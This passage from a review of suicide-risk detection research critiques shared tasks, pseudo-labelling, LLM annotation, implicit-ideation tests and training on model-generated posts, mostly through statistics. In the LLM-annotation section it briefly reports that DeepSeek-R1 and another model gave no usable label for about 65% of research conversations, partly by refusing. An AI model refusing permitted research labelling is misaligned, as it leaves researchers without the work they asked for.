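| 30 days | Baseline | 7 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 0.636 | 0.661 |
| 30 days | UlyaLamia | 9 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 0.692 | 0.702 |
| 30 days | Flag everyone | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| Six months | Baseline | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 0.710 | 0.764 |
| Six months | ScyLab | 11 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0.815 | 0.844 |
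| Six months | Flag everyone | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.667 | 0.5 |

Five teams submitted three runs for each subtask. With 30 days of tweets, only one of the 15 runs had a higher F1 than the baseline, and it was also the only one to do better than flagging everyone. With six months, four runs beat the baseline.

ScyLab's winning model was designed for scarce labels. It was also a logistic regression, but a Bayesian one, which starts from an expectation of how much each feature should matter. ScyLab took some of these expectations from an earlier study of depression and language on Facebook, so the training data from 164 people were needed only to adjust them. The model raised one false alarm, a rate of 0.067. It found the same number of attempts as the baseline, and its higher F1 comes entirely from raising four fewer false alarms.

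Four people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate (1 of 15 controls) is 0.2% to 32%, and for recall (11 of 15 attempts) it is 45% to 92%. ScyLab's run was also the best of 15 on the same 30 people, so its score is probably partly due to luck. MacAvaney and colleagues suggest that judging tweets one by one, as UlyaLamia did, suits the short period and that dictionary-based methods like ScyLab's suit the long one. They could be right, but chance could also explain why neither team beat the baseline on its other subtask.

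The paper's conclusion gives the best F1 as 0.823, but its own results table lists that figure as an F2 score, from a run by the team NUSIDS whose F1 was 0.703. F2 gives recall more weight than precision:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

NUSIDS found nearly all the attempts but also flagged about 70% of the controls. Flagging everyone would have scored an F2 of 0.833, slightly higher than the score in the conclusion.

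One-to-one matching suits the organisers' question of whether the language of people who later attempt suicide differs from that of similar people who don't. The six-month results of ScyLab and the baseline are some evidence that it does. Because the test is balanced, it can't show how precise a detector would be in use. Eleven of ScyLab's twelve alarms were right, but at the yearly attempt rate of American adults only about one in eleven would be right. Each person's tweets also stopped at the date of the attempt, or at the matching date for a control, and a live service wouldn't know that date in advance.

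Suicide attempts are still a better prediction target than the proxies and clinical guesses used in most other datasets. A future test with the same kind of labels and a few thousand donors could answer questions that this one left open.

### Twenty-one teams joined and five finished

NORC gave accounts to 21 teams, and five submitted results by the deadline. The organisers asked all the teams for comments, including those that dropped out. Some teams drop out of any competition, and the organisers don't report how many teams gave each reason, but the complaints were mostly about the enclave.

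NORC used the same procedures as it does for government agencies, and these could not keep up with the number of new teams. People waited longer than they expected for accounts, then waited again while staff reviewed their software. They could not paste in code, so some considered retyping it by hand. Teams were spread over several continents but support staff worked in a single US time zone, so a simple question could take a day to answer. The fastest computers did not support notebooks, the interactive documents in which many researchers write and test code. The deadline made unplanned downtime more disruptive.

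MacAvaney and colleagues point out that many of these delays are inherent in the protection, because a person has to look at everything that crosses the boundary. They recommend allowing more lead time and asking teams early what software they need. They also question whether a short competition suits an enclave. Hospital researchers share MIMIC, a large database of intensive-care records, over years and with no common deadline, and a similarly gradual intake would have spread out the requests. All 21 teams got several more months of access after the competition, and some said they were grateful to work on data they could not otherwise have seen.

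### Enclaves and donated data since 2021

CLPsych used the NORC enclave again the next year, for Reddit posts rather than donated data. *Overview of the CLPsych 2022 Shared Task* (Tsakalidis, Chim and colleagues, 2022) describes several improvements, including notebooks and a chat channel where teams helped one another. The cost of running the enclave limited the task to 15 of the 37 teams that applied. About a week before the deadline, a technical fault stopped several teams from running their code, and the organisers sent the data outside the enclave, relying on the agreements everyone had signed. Three of the nine teams that submitted worked wholly or mostly inside the enclave.

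Going back to Reddit also meant relying on clinical judgement again. Four clinical psychologists relabelled many of the Maryland users alongside newly collected ones, and their agreement was only 0.43, against 0.81 among Maryland's specialists. Tsakalidis and colleagues attributed the lower agreement to the psychologists' broader expertise and to the near absence of people at no risk, who are the easiest to label. Using reported attempts as labels avoids disagreement between annotators, but depends on the donor's memory and honesty.

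NORC's general enclave is still running, with more than 1,000 users from over 100 organisations (NORC, 2025), but the projects NORC highlights concern subjects such as labour statistics, farming and health costs. Research on suicide-related posts seems to have moved to lighter arrangements. *Beyond the Flag* (September 2026) plans to release post identifiers, labels and code that fetches the posts from Reddit again. This leaves out deleted posts and costs almost nothing, but an identifier leads straight to the original post and its username. For the official narratives of suicide deaths, the CDC approves individual researchers who can show that they will keep the records secure, according to *A Multi-Stage Large Language Model Framework for Extracting Suicide-Related Social Determinants* (2025). Federated learning, which FedMentor uses, leaves text in place as an enclave does, but sends the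 model to each site.

Donors to OurDataHelps had entrusted their posts to a private company, Qntfy. In October 2021, SonderMind, which matches clients with therapists, announced that it had bought Qntfy. Vator, a technology news site, reported that Qntfy would become SonderMind's data science division, but did not explain what would happen to the donated data. An enclave's controls on researchers do not extend to the sale of the company that supplied the data.

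Later projects have collected personal data along with better information about the people it came from. *A Picture May Be Worth a Thousand Lives* (2023) pairs images that participants had uploaded to Facebook with their answers to the C-SSRS, a clinical measure of suicidal ideation, whereas OurDataHelps had only a history of attempts. *How Phone Data Can Help With Suicide Prevention* (Grimes, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Black Box Project, in which Stop Soldier Suicide, an American charity for veterans and serving troops, studies phone data from before a suicide. The project has a forensics laboratory and a manager who works with families, so it can study deaths, which were rare among the OurDataHelps donations.

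People could also donate their search histories. Homiar, Mosser and colleagues argue that because search companies publish neither their suicide-risk algorithms nor the algorithms' accuracy, outsiders can check them only if people who have had suicidal thoughts donate their searches. The team found little guidance on how to ask for such donations.

Georgia Tech's *CANDOR*, a general portal for social media research, also combines data donation with restricted access. Participants request their archives from platforms such as Instagram and upload them. Software removes identifying details, and only authorised researchers can analyse the data, on the university's servers.

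## The 2024 IEEE Big Data Cup: training with few labelled posts

The 2021 CLPsych organisers had unusually good labels, but for only 97 people. In 2024, the organisers of a competition at IEEE BigData, an annual computing conference, challenged teams to work with few labels. They gave each team 500 labelled posts from r/SuicideWatch and 1,500 unlabelled ones, and let the teams decide how to use the unlabelled posts.

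### The contest

The posts came from a collection of 139,455 written in 2020 and 2021. According to *Evaluating Transformer Models for Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Pokrywka, Kaczmarek and Gorzelańczyk, 2024), the researchers who built the collection selected users whose posts contained terms associated with suicidal ideation, took each user's latest post, and labelled 500 of these. Using the four levels described earlier, they labelled 129 posts "indicator" (no explicit expression about suicide), 190 "ideation", 140 "behavior" and 41 "attempt".

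The organisers ranked entries by weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the four levels in proportion to their size, so "attempt" counts for only about 8% of the score. A model that never recognised an attempt but had an F1 of 0.80 on each of the other three levels would get a weighted F1 of 0.73 and a macro F1 of 0.60. In *The 3rd IEEE BigData Challenge Cup*, the organisers, Li, Wang and colleagues, proposed macro F1 for the 2026 edition.

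Twenty-one teams submitted entries and 13 reached the final evaluation, where the highest score was 0.7605 (*Overview of IEEE BigData 2024 Cup Challenges*, 2024). Pokrywka and colleagues came second. Lovitt, Ma and colleagues came fourth, scoring 0.7463 on a test set that they say had 100 posts (*Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Semi-Supervised Learning*, 2024). With so few posts, the gap between first and fourth place is one or two posts, and the margin of error on a score of 0.75 is about 0.08 either way, so the ranking is weak evidence of which method was best.

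### Pseudo-labelling

A pseudo-label is a label that a model gives to an unlabelled post and that developers then use for training. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled posts, or instruct an LLM to do the task.
2. Have the model label the unlabelled posts.
3. Keep the labels that are most likely to be right, either because the model gave them a high probability or because several models agree on them.
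4. Add those posts to the training set and train again.
5. Repeat with the posts that are left.

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on labelled and unlabelled examples together. It can work because the unlabelled posts contain more ways of saying the same thing. If a model recognises "I want to die", it can label an unlabelled post that contains those words and learn from the rest of the post how people who feel this way write.

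It can also go wrong, as this invented example shows. Suppose three of a team's labelled posts contain the word "tired", and all three express ideation. For simplicity, the model judges a post by one word at a time, and estimates the probability of ideation as (ideation posts with the word + 1) ÷ (all posts with the word + 2). The team keeps any label with a probability of at least 80%.

- In the first round, the estimate for "tired" is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Twenty unlabelled posts contain the word. Five express ideation and the other 15 are by people who slept badly, but the model labels all 20 as ideation and the team keeps all 20 labels.
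- After retraining, the estimate is 24 ÷ 25, or 96%. The true share is 8 of 23, or 35%.
- Six of the wrongly labelled posts also mention a night shift, which none of the original labelled posts did. The estimate for "night shift" is now 7 ÷ 8, or 88%, so the model starts labelling posts about night shifts as ideation even if nobody in them is tired.

The threshold did not help because the model became more confident as the errors accumulated, and only a label from outside the loop could have corrected the model.

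Lovitt and colleagues had a version of this problem when they started with RoBERTa, a pretrained model related to BERT. Almost all the labels above their confidence threshold belonged to the largest category. Each round added more posts from that category, which made the model more confident about it and worse overall. They fixed this by sorting the new labels by category and keeping the most confident 25% within each, so that larger categories didn't crowd out "attempt". They ran the procedure five times, each time holding back a different fifth of the labelled posts, and gave each unlabelled post the label it received in most runs.

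All five runs agreed on 1,056 of the 1,500 posts. Two annotators checked the other 444 and found that 287 of the majority labels (64.6%) were right. They corrected the rest, and the team trained a final model on all 2,000 posts.

| Training data | Accuracy | Macro F1 | F1 on "attempt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 labelled posts | 0.648 | 0.599 | 0.467 |
| With 1,500 pseudo-labels, partly checked | 0.760 | 0.745 | 0.720 |

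This is a large improvement, but some of it comes from ordinary labelling. The annotators checked 444 posts, which nearly doubled the number of posts a person had read, and Lovitt and colleagues did not test how much the model would have gained from those 444 alone. Unchecked pseudo-labels raised the F1 on "attempt" only to 0.589. The scores in the table are probably also a little too high, because they come from tests on the 500 labelled posts, and each of those posts had helped train four of the five runs that produced the pseudo-labels. The contest score of 0.7463 on unseen posts suggests that this effect was small.

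### Ensembles and larger models

Another team prompted LLMs to pseudo-label the unlabelled posts, and used fine-tuning to make the labels more accurate. Their final system was an ensemble, a group of models whose answers are combined. It included Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which they only prompted, and fine-tuned versions of three smaller models, Llama3-8B, Llama3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.) The ensemble scored about 5 points higher than the individual models.

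Ensembles help to the extent that their members make different mistakes. If three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them are right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70%. Models trained on much the same internet text and the same 500 posts fall in between, so a gain of 5 points is about what one would expect.

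Pokrywka and colleagues came second without using the 1,500 unlabelled posts. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the labelled posts through the company's online service. The fine-tuned model beat a locally fine-tuned DeBERTa and GPT-4o prompted with examples. According to IEEE BigData's summary of the competition, 11 teams used smaller models such as BERT and RoBERTa, five used LLMs, and the LLMs gave good results with less adjustment.

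Later work has mostly gone in this direction. For the 2026 edition, the organisers released the 1,635 labelled posts, about three times as many as in 2024. Li, Li and Gao (2026), in *Beyond Final-Token Classification*, fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on these posts, with no other labelled examples. For each risk level they wrote a card with a definition, rules for what counts and what doesn't, and common confusions, and the model answered yes or no to each card. A simple classifier that used the model's internal state as it answered did slightly better than the answers themselves, with a weighted F1 of 0.837 against 0.824 on posts by people whose posts the model had not seen. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.1 to 2.6 points. An extra round of training on the hardest errors lowered the macro F1 for contributing factors by 12 points.

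The 0.837 is not directly comparable with the 0.7605 that won in 2024, because the posts are different and the team measured it on its own held-out data. The system ranked ninth on the public leaderboard, whose scores also covered the evidence and the contributing factors.

### LLMs as annotators

If LLMs can label posts well enough to train other models, they could also do much of the labelling for a whole dataset. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SuiChat-CN* with messages from 20 public Chinese-language Telegram groups about suicide. They split the chats into short conversations and sorted these into six categories adapted from the C-SSRS.

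Wang and colleagues used both people and models to label conversations. Three graduate students in psychology began with 300 conversations, and their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.57 to 0.73 after three revisions of the guidelines. In the main round it stayed between 0.84 and 0.88. Separately, 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, each labelled 11,189 conversations. Wang and colleagues accepted a label if at least two-thirds of the models that gave an answer chose it. This produced labels for 7,148 conversations (63.9%), and they left the other 4,041 for people to decide.

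The 17 models had a kappa of 0.42. That is close to the 0.43 among the clinical psychologists in the 2022 CLPsych task, so it need not mean that the models labelled poorly, but the students reading the same kind of chats agreed with each other far more. These figures don't measure how often the models' vote matches a clinician's judgement, which a developer would need to know.

The nearest evidence is how well individual models reproduced the benchmark's reference labels. The best model got about 76% right when given three examples per category. Models with similar overall accuracy differed widely in recognising suicide attempts, the category that matters most. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were both about 75% accurate, but V3 recognised 45% of the attempts and R1 82%. The reference labels are not a clinical standard either, since they rest mainly on the students' work.

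Voting among models has three weaknesses here. First, the votes are not independent. Models from the Qwen family made up at least five of the 17 voters and agreed with one another much more than with the rest. Wang and colleagues show that removing any single model changes at most 0.6% of the labels, but removing a whole family would be a harder test. Second, DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model gave no usable label for about 65% of the conversations, because they refused or answered in the wrong format. Third, Wang and colleagues say they left the conversations on which the models disagreed out of both training and evaluation. This removes the most ambiguous conversations, which would make any score measured on the remainder look better than performance on ordinary chats.

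It would be sensible for models to label the clear cases and people to label the disputed ones, as Lovitt and colleagues did with their 444 posts. People also need to check a random sample of the unanimous labels, because models that make the same mistakes will agree on wrong labels.

### Ideation without explicit words

One likely blind spot is implicit ideation, where the writer hints at suicide through metaphor, slang or remarks about being a burden. The contest's categories cannot single it out, because their definitions put a post that hints at suicide without mentioning it in "indicator", along with posts by people worried about a friend.

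In the Telegram groups, 37.6% of the high-risk conversations contained only implicit signals, such as abbreviations and words that sound like other words. This share depends on the word list, which had 390 implicit entries and 52 explicit ones. The dataset included only conversations containing a word that Wang and colleagues were already looking for, so it misses hints they had not thought of.

*Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSuiMind, a test set of 1,308 posts that imply suicidal ideation without stating it. An LLM wrote each post by combining a thinking pattern linked to suicide, such as seeing everything as total failure, with a situation such as losing a job. Two annotators had to agree that each post contained ideation. Eight models replied to the posts, and the share of replies that GPT-4 judged suitable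 ranged from 36% for Llama-3-70B to 86% for Gemini 1.5. A model can notice the danger and still reply badly, so these figures are not detection rates, though they are often taken as such. When the researchers hinted to the models that the writer was in distress, seven of the eight gave harmful replies less often, but six of the eight also gave suitable replies less often.

*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) measured detection directly on a version of DeepSuiMind with 1,605 posts. It also tested on Reddit posts, half from r/SuicideWatch and half from a forum for teenagers.

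| System | Implicit posts found | F1 on Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, told to be balanced | 51.7% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5, told to suspect suicide when in doubt | 99.0% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to be balanced | 94.0% | 0.92 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on the Reddit posts | 88.5% | 0.97 |
| Two-stage voting with LLMs | 99.9% | 0.98 |
| A program that flags everything | 100% | 0.67 |

In the two-stage system, BERT classifies the short posts it is confident about, which made up about two-thirds of the Reddit test. The rest go to three LLM prompts, one biased towards labelling a post suicidal, one biased against it and one balanced. The system takes a vote, and BERT breaks ties.

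GPT-5 missed nearly half of the implicit posts with one instruction and almost none with another. It probably picked up the hints in both cases, and the instruction changed how much evidence it needed to flag a post. The second instruction made it more suspicious, which also led to more false alarms. The F1 and recall with that instruction on the balanced Reddit test imply that GPT-5 flagged about 82% of the posts from the teenagers' forum.

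The 99.9% is less impressive than it looks because every post in DeepSuiMind is labelled suicidal, so a system can't raise a false alarm. The last row of the table shows how easy the test is to beat. The Reddit half does include harmless posts, but they come from the teenagers' forum, so a system can again tell the two groups apart by topic. A better test would mix implicit ideation with equally gloomy posts by people who are not suicidal. An LLM also wrote the posts in DeepSuiMind, and these may be easier for other LLMs to recognise than hints at suicide written by real people.

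Explicit words can also mislead. In *Integrating Supervised Extractive and Generative Language Models for Suicide Risk Evidence Summarization*, Tanaka and Fukazawa (2024) trained BERT for the 2024 CLPsych competition on sentences that they had labelled automatically with a list of suicidal phrases. They won the part on finding supporting passages. But many of their worst selections were sentences in which people denied being suicidal or described someone else's attempt, because the phrase list had labelled such sentences as suicidal.

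### Sending posts to a company or running a model locally

Developers who use an LLM must also decide where it runs. With a hosted model such as GPT-4o, every post goes to the company that operates it. Pokrywka and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, which gave OpenAI the labels as well as the text. Researchers can run an open-weight model on their own computer, so nobody else needs to receive the posts.

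The CLPsych 2024 organisers built their task around open models. Tanaka and Fukazawa ruled out hosted models to keep the Maryland posts confidential. Blanco-Cuaresma (2024), in *Psychological Assessments with Large Language Models*, argued that sending such text to a third party may breach the privacy rules of hospitals and other medical institutions. He ran six open models, each with 7 billion parameters, on a 2020 MacBook Air without any fine-tuning. To stop the models inventing quotations, he restricted their output to words that appeared in the post, in their original order. The models took about 15 seconds per post, and his best entry ranked second of 14 for summaries and tenth of 15 for selecting passages.

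Hosted services may also block posts about suicide. When Lovitt and colleagues sent the contest posts to GPT-3.5, the service repeatedly returned errors for inappropriate content, so they switched to Llama3-8B, which they could run themselves.

The results from the Telegram chats give a rough idea of what local models cost in accuracy. The scores are macro F1.

| Model | Runs locally? | Prompted, no examples | Fine-tuned |
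|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 0.76 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.71 | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Yes | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Llama3-8B | Yes | 0.23 | 0.83 |

Small local models do badly with prompting alone, but after fine-tuning they beat every prompted model, hosted or local. Fine-tuning requires labelled data, which most projects lack. It is uncertain how the fine-tuned models would do on labels made entirely by clinicians, because Wang and colleagues trained them on labels chosen by a vote of the 17 models.

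In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the best open models were level with the best hosted ones. Kimi-K2 had the highest score with no examples (0.763), and Seed-OSS-36B had the highest with a few (0.773). The paper concludes that proprietary models consistently do better than open ones, but it counts both of these as proprietary, although its own appendix lists them as open. Kimi-K2 has a trillion parameters and needs a server, whereas Seed-OSS-36B can run on a well-equipped workstation. Google and OpenAI have since replaced the hosted models that were tested, so their current ones may be ahead.

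A system described as "local" may also run on outside computers. Li, Li and Gao call their 2026 system local because it uses no online LLM service, but they ran it on Google Colab, which rents out Google's computers. Google supplies the machine there rather than feeding the posts to its own model, but the text still sits on a company's servers.

Whatever model a team uses, it can make posts public by printing them in its paper. Pokrywka and colleagues included one sample post, shortened to 500 characters, from each of the four levels of the training data. Wang and colleagues replaced users' names with codes and withhold their dataset because it is sensitive, but their appendix reproduces original messages from the groups.

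## The University of Ottawa experiments: training on posts written by language models

Every team in the 2024 contest used posts written by real people. An LLM can also write the posts, and because developers ask it for either a suicidal or a non-suicidal post, each one is already labelled. A team that trained on such posts would not have to collect strangers' messages or pay clinicians to label them, and it could request posts on subjects missing from its data. *Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation*, a review of 25 studies, lists LLM-generated text among the promising solutions to the shortage of data.

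Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2024), in *Socially Aware Synthetic Data Generation for Suicidal Ideation Detection*, tried training on generated posts with the Maryland dataset. They report that a classifier trained only on generated posts came fairly close to one trained on real posts, and that one trained on generated posts plus 30% of the real data did slightly better than one trained on all the real data. The evidence for that improvement is weak, mostly because of how the team measured it.

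### How the team made the posts

The team searched the psychology literature for themes that often accompany suicidal thoughts and chose 14: depression, anxiety, hopelessness, anger, perfectionism, family problems, relationship problems, unemployment, financial crisis, education, bullying, bereavement, immigration and racism. They then used GPT-3.5 (which ran ChatGPT at the time), Google's Flan-T5 and Meta's Llama 2 to write posts on each theme.

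The prompt defined non-suicidal and suicidal posts using the wording for the lowest and highest levels of Maryland's four-level scale. One variant added eight real examples from the Maryland training data, two for each level, and another left out the themes. This produced nine datasets of 395 to 646 posts each.

An invented pair on perfectionism gives the flavour:

- **Suicidal:** "Another B. Nobody said anything at dinner, and I don't see why I should still be here."
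- **Non-suicidal:** "I used to cry over every B. My counsellor really helped, and I'm proud of how far I've come."

All four non-suicidal samples that the team printed end as hopefully as this one. Real people whom readers rated at no or low risk had still posted in r/SuicideWatch, and probably few of them were reporting a recovery. A classifier trained on the generated posts can therefore learn to recognise happy endings, which will be of little use on the real forum.

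The team fine-tuned ALBERT and DistilBERT, two compact variants of BERT, on the generated posts and tested them on 172 people from the Maryland dataset. They counted the 62 people at no or low risk as non-suicidal and the 110 at moderate or severe risk as suicidal. The prompt had described only the two extreme risk levels, so the generated posts did not represent the levels of 66 of the 172 people.

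Two annotators also checked a tenth of the generated posts and changed 11% of the labels. These posts became a second test set. Nobody checked the training posts, so about 11% of their labels may be wrong too.

### What the classifiers scored

The table gives ALBERT's results on the Maryland test set. The last row is a program that calls everyone suicidal.

| Training data | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
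| All the real training data (561 people) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5, no themes | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5, themes | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5, themes and eight real examples | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Flan-T5, no themes | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Flan-T5, themes | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2, no themes | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Llama 2, themes | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| All three models, themes | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, themes, plus 30% of the real data | 0.83 | 0.88 |
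| None (flag everyone) | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Naming the themes in the prompt helped Flan-T5 and Llama 2 a great deal. It made almost no difference to GPT-3.5, perhaps because GPT-3.5 already wrote about a good range of problems without them. The eight real examples made the GPT-3.5 posts worse as training data.

An F1 of 0.82 from generated posts alone is only slightly above the 0.78 for flagging everyone, because 64% of the people in the test set count as suicidal. The accuracy of 0.77 is better evidence that the classifier learned something. The two scores together also show roughly what it got wrong. F1 can be written as

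F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + errors)

where hits are the suicidal people the classifier found, and errors are the people it missed plus its false alarms. An accuracy of 0.77 on 172 people means about 40 errors, and an F1 of 0.82 then implies about 91 hits. So the classifier missed about 19 of the 110 suicidal people and flagged about 21 of the other 62, a false-alarm rate of around a third.

The team also had GPT-3.5 write posts for all four risk levels, but classifiers trained on them performed poorly. ALBERT's F1 was 0.43 without real examples in the prompt and 0.27 with them. DistilBERT's accuracy was 6%, lower than the 12% it would have got by always choosing the rarest level. Such a low score suggests a problem besides weak training data, perhaps a mismatch in how the team numbered the levels. Ghanadian and colleagues blamed the unclear boundaries between levels and continued with two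 categories, which cannot separate severe risk from moderate.

### Did generated posts beat real ones?

The team claims that F1 improved from 0.87 with all the real data to 0.88 with 30% of it plus the generated posts. With 172 test cases, an accuracy of 0.87 has a margin of error of about 5 points, and a one-point difference is about two people. The team repeated the mixed run with three different samples of the real data and found little variation, but every run used the same 172 people for testing.

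Accuracy, however, fell from 0.87 to 0.83, which is about seven more people classified wrongly. By the same arithmetic, the mixed classifier found nearly all the suicidal people but also flagged around 25 of the 62 others. It flagged people more readily, which tends to raise F1 when most of the people tested are at risk.

The two F1 scores are probably not the same measure. The classifier trained on real data had an accuracy of 0.87, which on this test means 22 or 23 errors. If these were all missed cases, its F1 for the suicidal category would be 0.88 or 0.89, and if they were all false alarms, it would be about 0.91. No mixture of the two gives the reported F1 of 0.87. The mixed classifier's 0.88 seems to be the F1 for the suicidal category, and on that measure the classifier trained on real data did at least as well.

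The most likely explanation is that the baseline comes from a different task. Ghanadian and colleagues report the same baseline scores for sorting people into two levels as for sorting them into four, and they took the baseline classifiers from their 2023 study, which used four. Merging levels can make a wrong answer right, since calling a severe case moderate is no longer a mistake, but it can't make a right answer wrong. A classifier with 87% accuracy on four levels would therefore do better on two, and the classifiers trained on generated posts would have had a higher baseline to beat.

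The team never ran the most important comparison, which was to train a classifier on the 30% of real data alone (about 168 people). Adding 10%, 20% and 30% of the real data to the generated posts raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.75, 0.81 and 0.83. This is what one would expect if the classifier learned mostly from the real posts. The generated posts may also have helped, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

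### The 2025 follow-up

A stronger argument for generated posts is that they can cover subjects that people rarely write about online. Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2025), in *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts*, looked for such gaps. They took 23 risk factors from 51 studies, gave topic-modelling software a few seed words for each, and had it match posts from three Reddit datasets to the nearest theme. Of 490 Maryland posts, it matched 115 to depression, 52 to anxiety, and none to racism, immigration or prejudice against sexual minorities.

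Some of these gaps are probably real, since stigma discourages people from mentioning certain subjects. But the software found no anger or bereavement in any of the three datasets, which is hard to believe of posts from a suicide-support forum. Its seed words for anger were "outrage" and "annoyed". The software also first matches each post to the single theme it most resembles, so a post about depression after a parent's death may count only as depression.

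The team then had GPT-3.5 write posts on the missing themes and trained ALBERT on 908 generated posts and about 147 real ones. The F1 on Maryland data rose from 0.87 to 0.91, which the team described as a significant improvement. Accuracy rose only from 0.87 to 0.88, which means the model classified one or two more people correctly. The baseline scores are the same as in 2024, so they have the same problem.

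The gain was much larger on generated test posts, where F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.90. Those posts covered the missing themes, but language models had written them in the same way as the training posts. The team would have needed real posts by people who write about racism to test whether a classifier now recognises suicidal ideation in them.

### Inside the classifiers

Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined what training on the generated posts had changed inside ALBERT. ALBERT's last layer represents each word or part of a word in a post as a list of 768 numbers. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each list from a dictionary of 4,096 features while using only a few at a time. If the method works well, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as talk of money.

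They then averaged the features over all the posts on a theme, did the same for general Reddit posts, and measured the cosine distance between the two averages, *a* and *b*:

distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The distance is 0 when the averages have the same proportions of each feature and grows as those proportions diverge. After training with generated posts, it increased for 11 of the 13 themes in the team's table. For relationship problems it rose from 0.18 to 0.51, and for immigration from 0.02 to 0.20. It fell slightly for the other two themes, hopelessness and unemployment.

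The team takes this as a sign that the classifier represents the themes more distinctly. However, the posts on each theme were generated and the general Reddit posts were real, so some of the distance may measure how well the classifier can tell generated text from human writing. A classifier trained on both could easily learn to do that. Comparing real posts on immigration with other real posts would avoid this problem. The team acknowledges that the distances also do not show that the classifier uses these features when it decides whether a post is suicidal.

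### How generated text differs from real text

Distribution shift is a difference between the texts a model learned from and the texts it has to classify, and the 2024 experiment shows a clear case. ALBERT trained on real data had an accuracy of 0.87 on text by real people and 0.67 on generated posts. Trained on the posts from all three language models, it had an accuracy of 0.77 on text by real people and 0.83 on generated posts. Ghanadian and colleagues attribute the weak result of the classifier trained on real data to the narrow range of themes in that data, but each classifier simply did better on the kind of text it had learned from.

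Narrow vocabulary is one possible cause. *Suicide Ideation Detection from Social Media Using Language Models*, a University of Ottawa thesis that draws this work together, concludes that the generated posts have a significantly less diverse vocabulary than real ones. The evidence is thin. It rests on Shannon entropy, which is highest when a text uses many different words about equally often:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

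Here *p* is each word's share of the text. Average entropy was 4.27 for the generated posts and 4.31 for the Maryland posts, but a third dataset of real Reddit posts also had 4.27. An entropy of 4.3 would mean a vocabulary of only about 20 equally common words, so the software was probably counting letters rather than words. The number of different words divided by the total was higher for the generated posts (73% against 61%), though that ratio tends to fall as texts get longer. The most telling figure is the spread in entropy, which was about three times as large across the Maryland posts as across the generated posts. This suggests that the models kept writing much the same sort of post.

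Differences in content are easier to see in medical notes. *Almost Clinical* (2026) compares generated mental health records with real ones. The generated records included textbook explanations of what common antidepressants are for, which clinicians leave out of notes to colleagues. They tended to prescribe several drugs at once, and sometimes recommended valproate for a woman of childbearing age, which doctors generally avoid because of the harm it can do. The drugs also varied by model, with clonazepam appearing almost only in Llama's records and escitalopram mostly in Mistral's. A classifier trained on such notes could learn these patterns as if they were facts about patients.

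People may not notice differences that software finds easily. Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, generated 3,137 notes modelled on the records of an American housing agency. Eight social workers each judged whether three notes were real. They got 15 of the 24 answers right, compared with about 12 expected from guessing. Seven of the eight mistook a short generated note for a real one, partly because they expected a model's writing to be polished. Yet a simple classifier that compared the notes' meanings separated real from generated with an AUC of 0.94 or 0.97, depending on which software encoded them.

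### Tests by other teams

In *Large Language Model-Based Text Data Augmentation and Detection of Suicidal Ideation*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked with comments from the Chinese platform Weibo. They fine-tuned two open-weight models to write suicidal comments, then trained classifiers on 6,000 real comments and 2,000 of the generated ones. On 1,000 real test comments, half of them suicidal, the accuracy of the best classifier rose from 0.81 to 0.86. Its false-alarm rate fell from 12% to 6%, which implies that recall rose from about 74% to 78%.

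This is better evidence than the Maryland results because the test is larger and the baseline is a classifier of the same type. The added comments also raised the share of suicidal comments from one in three to one in two, which alone can alter a classifier's behaviour. But that would normally cause more false alarms, so it doesn't explain why they fell. A more serious gap is that the team didn't test how much a generated comment helps compared with a real one. It had 15,813 real suicidal comments and trained the classifier on 2,000 of them, so it could have added 2,000 more real ones for comparison.

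*SynSym* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) did compare the two directly, for 14 symptoms of depression that include suicidal ideation. GPT-4o first split each symptom into about 18 narrower ideas, then wrote sentences for each idea and for combinations of symptoms that often occur together, 18,254 texts in all. Two psychiatrists gave a sample of the sentences almost perfect ratings. Kang and colleagues then trained a classifier and measured its macro F1 on three sets of real posts, two from Reddit (PsySym and PRIMATE) and one from Twitter (D2S).

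| Method | PsySym | PRIMATE | D2S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on real posts from the same set | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Trained on real posts from the other sets (best result) | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Trained on generated text only | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Trained on generated text, then real posts | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

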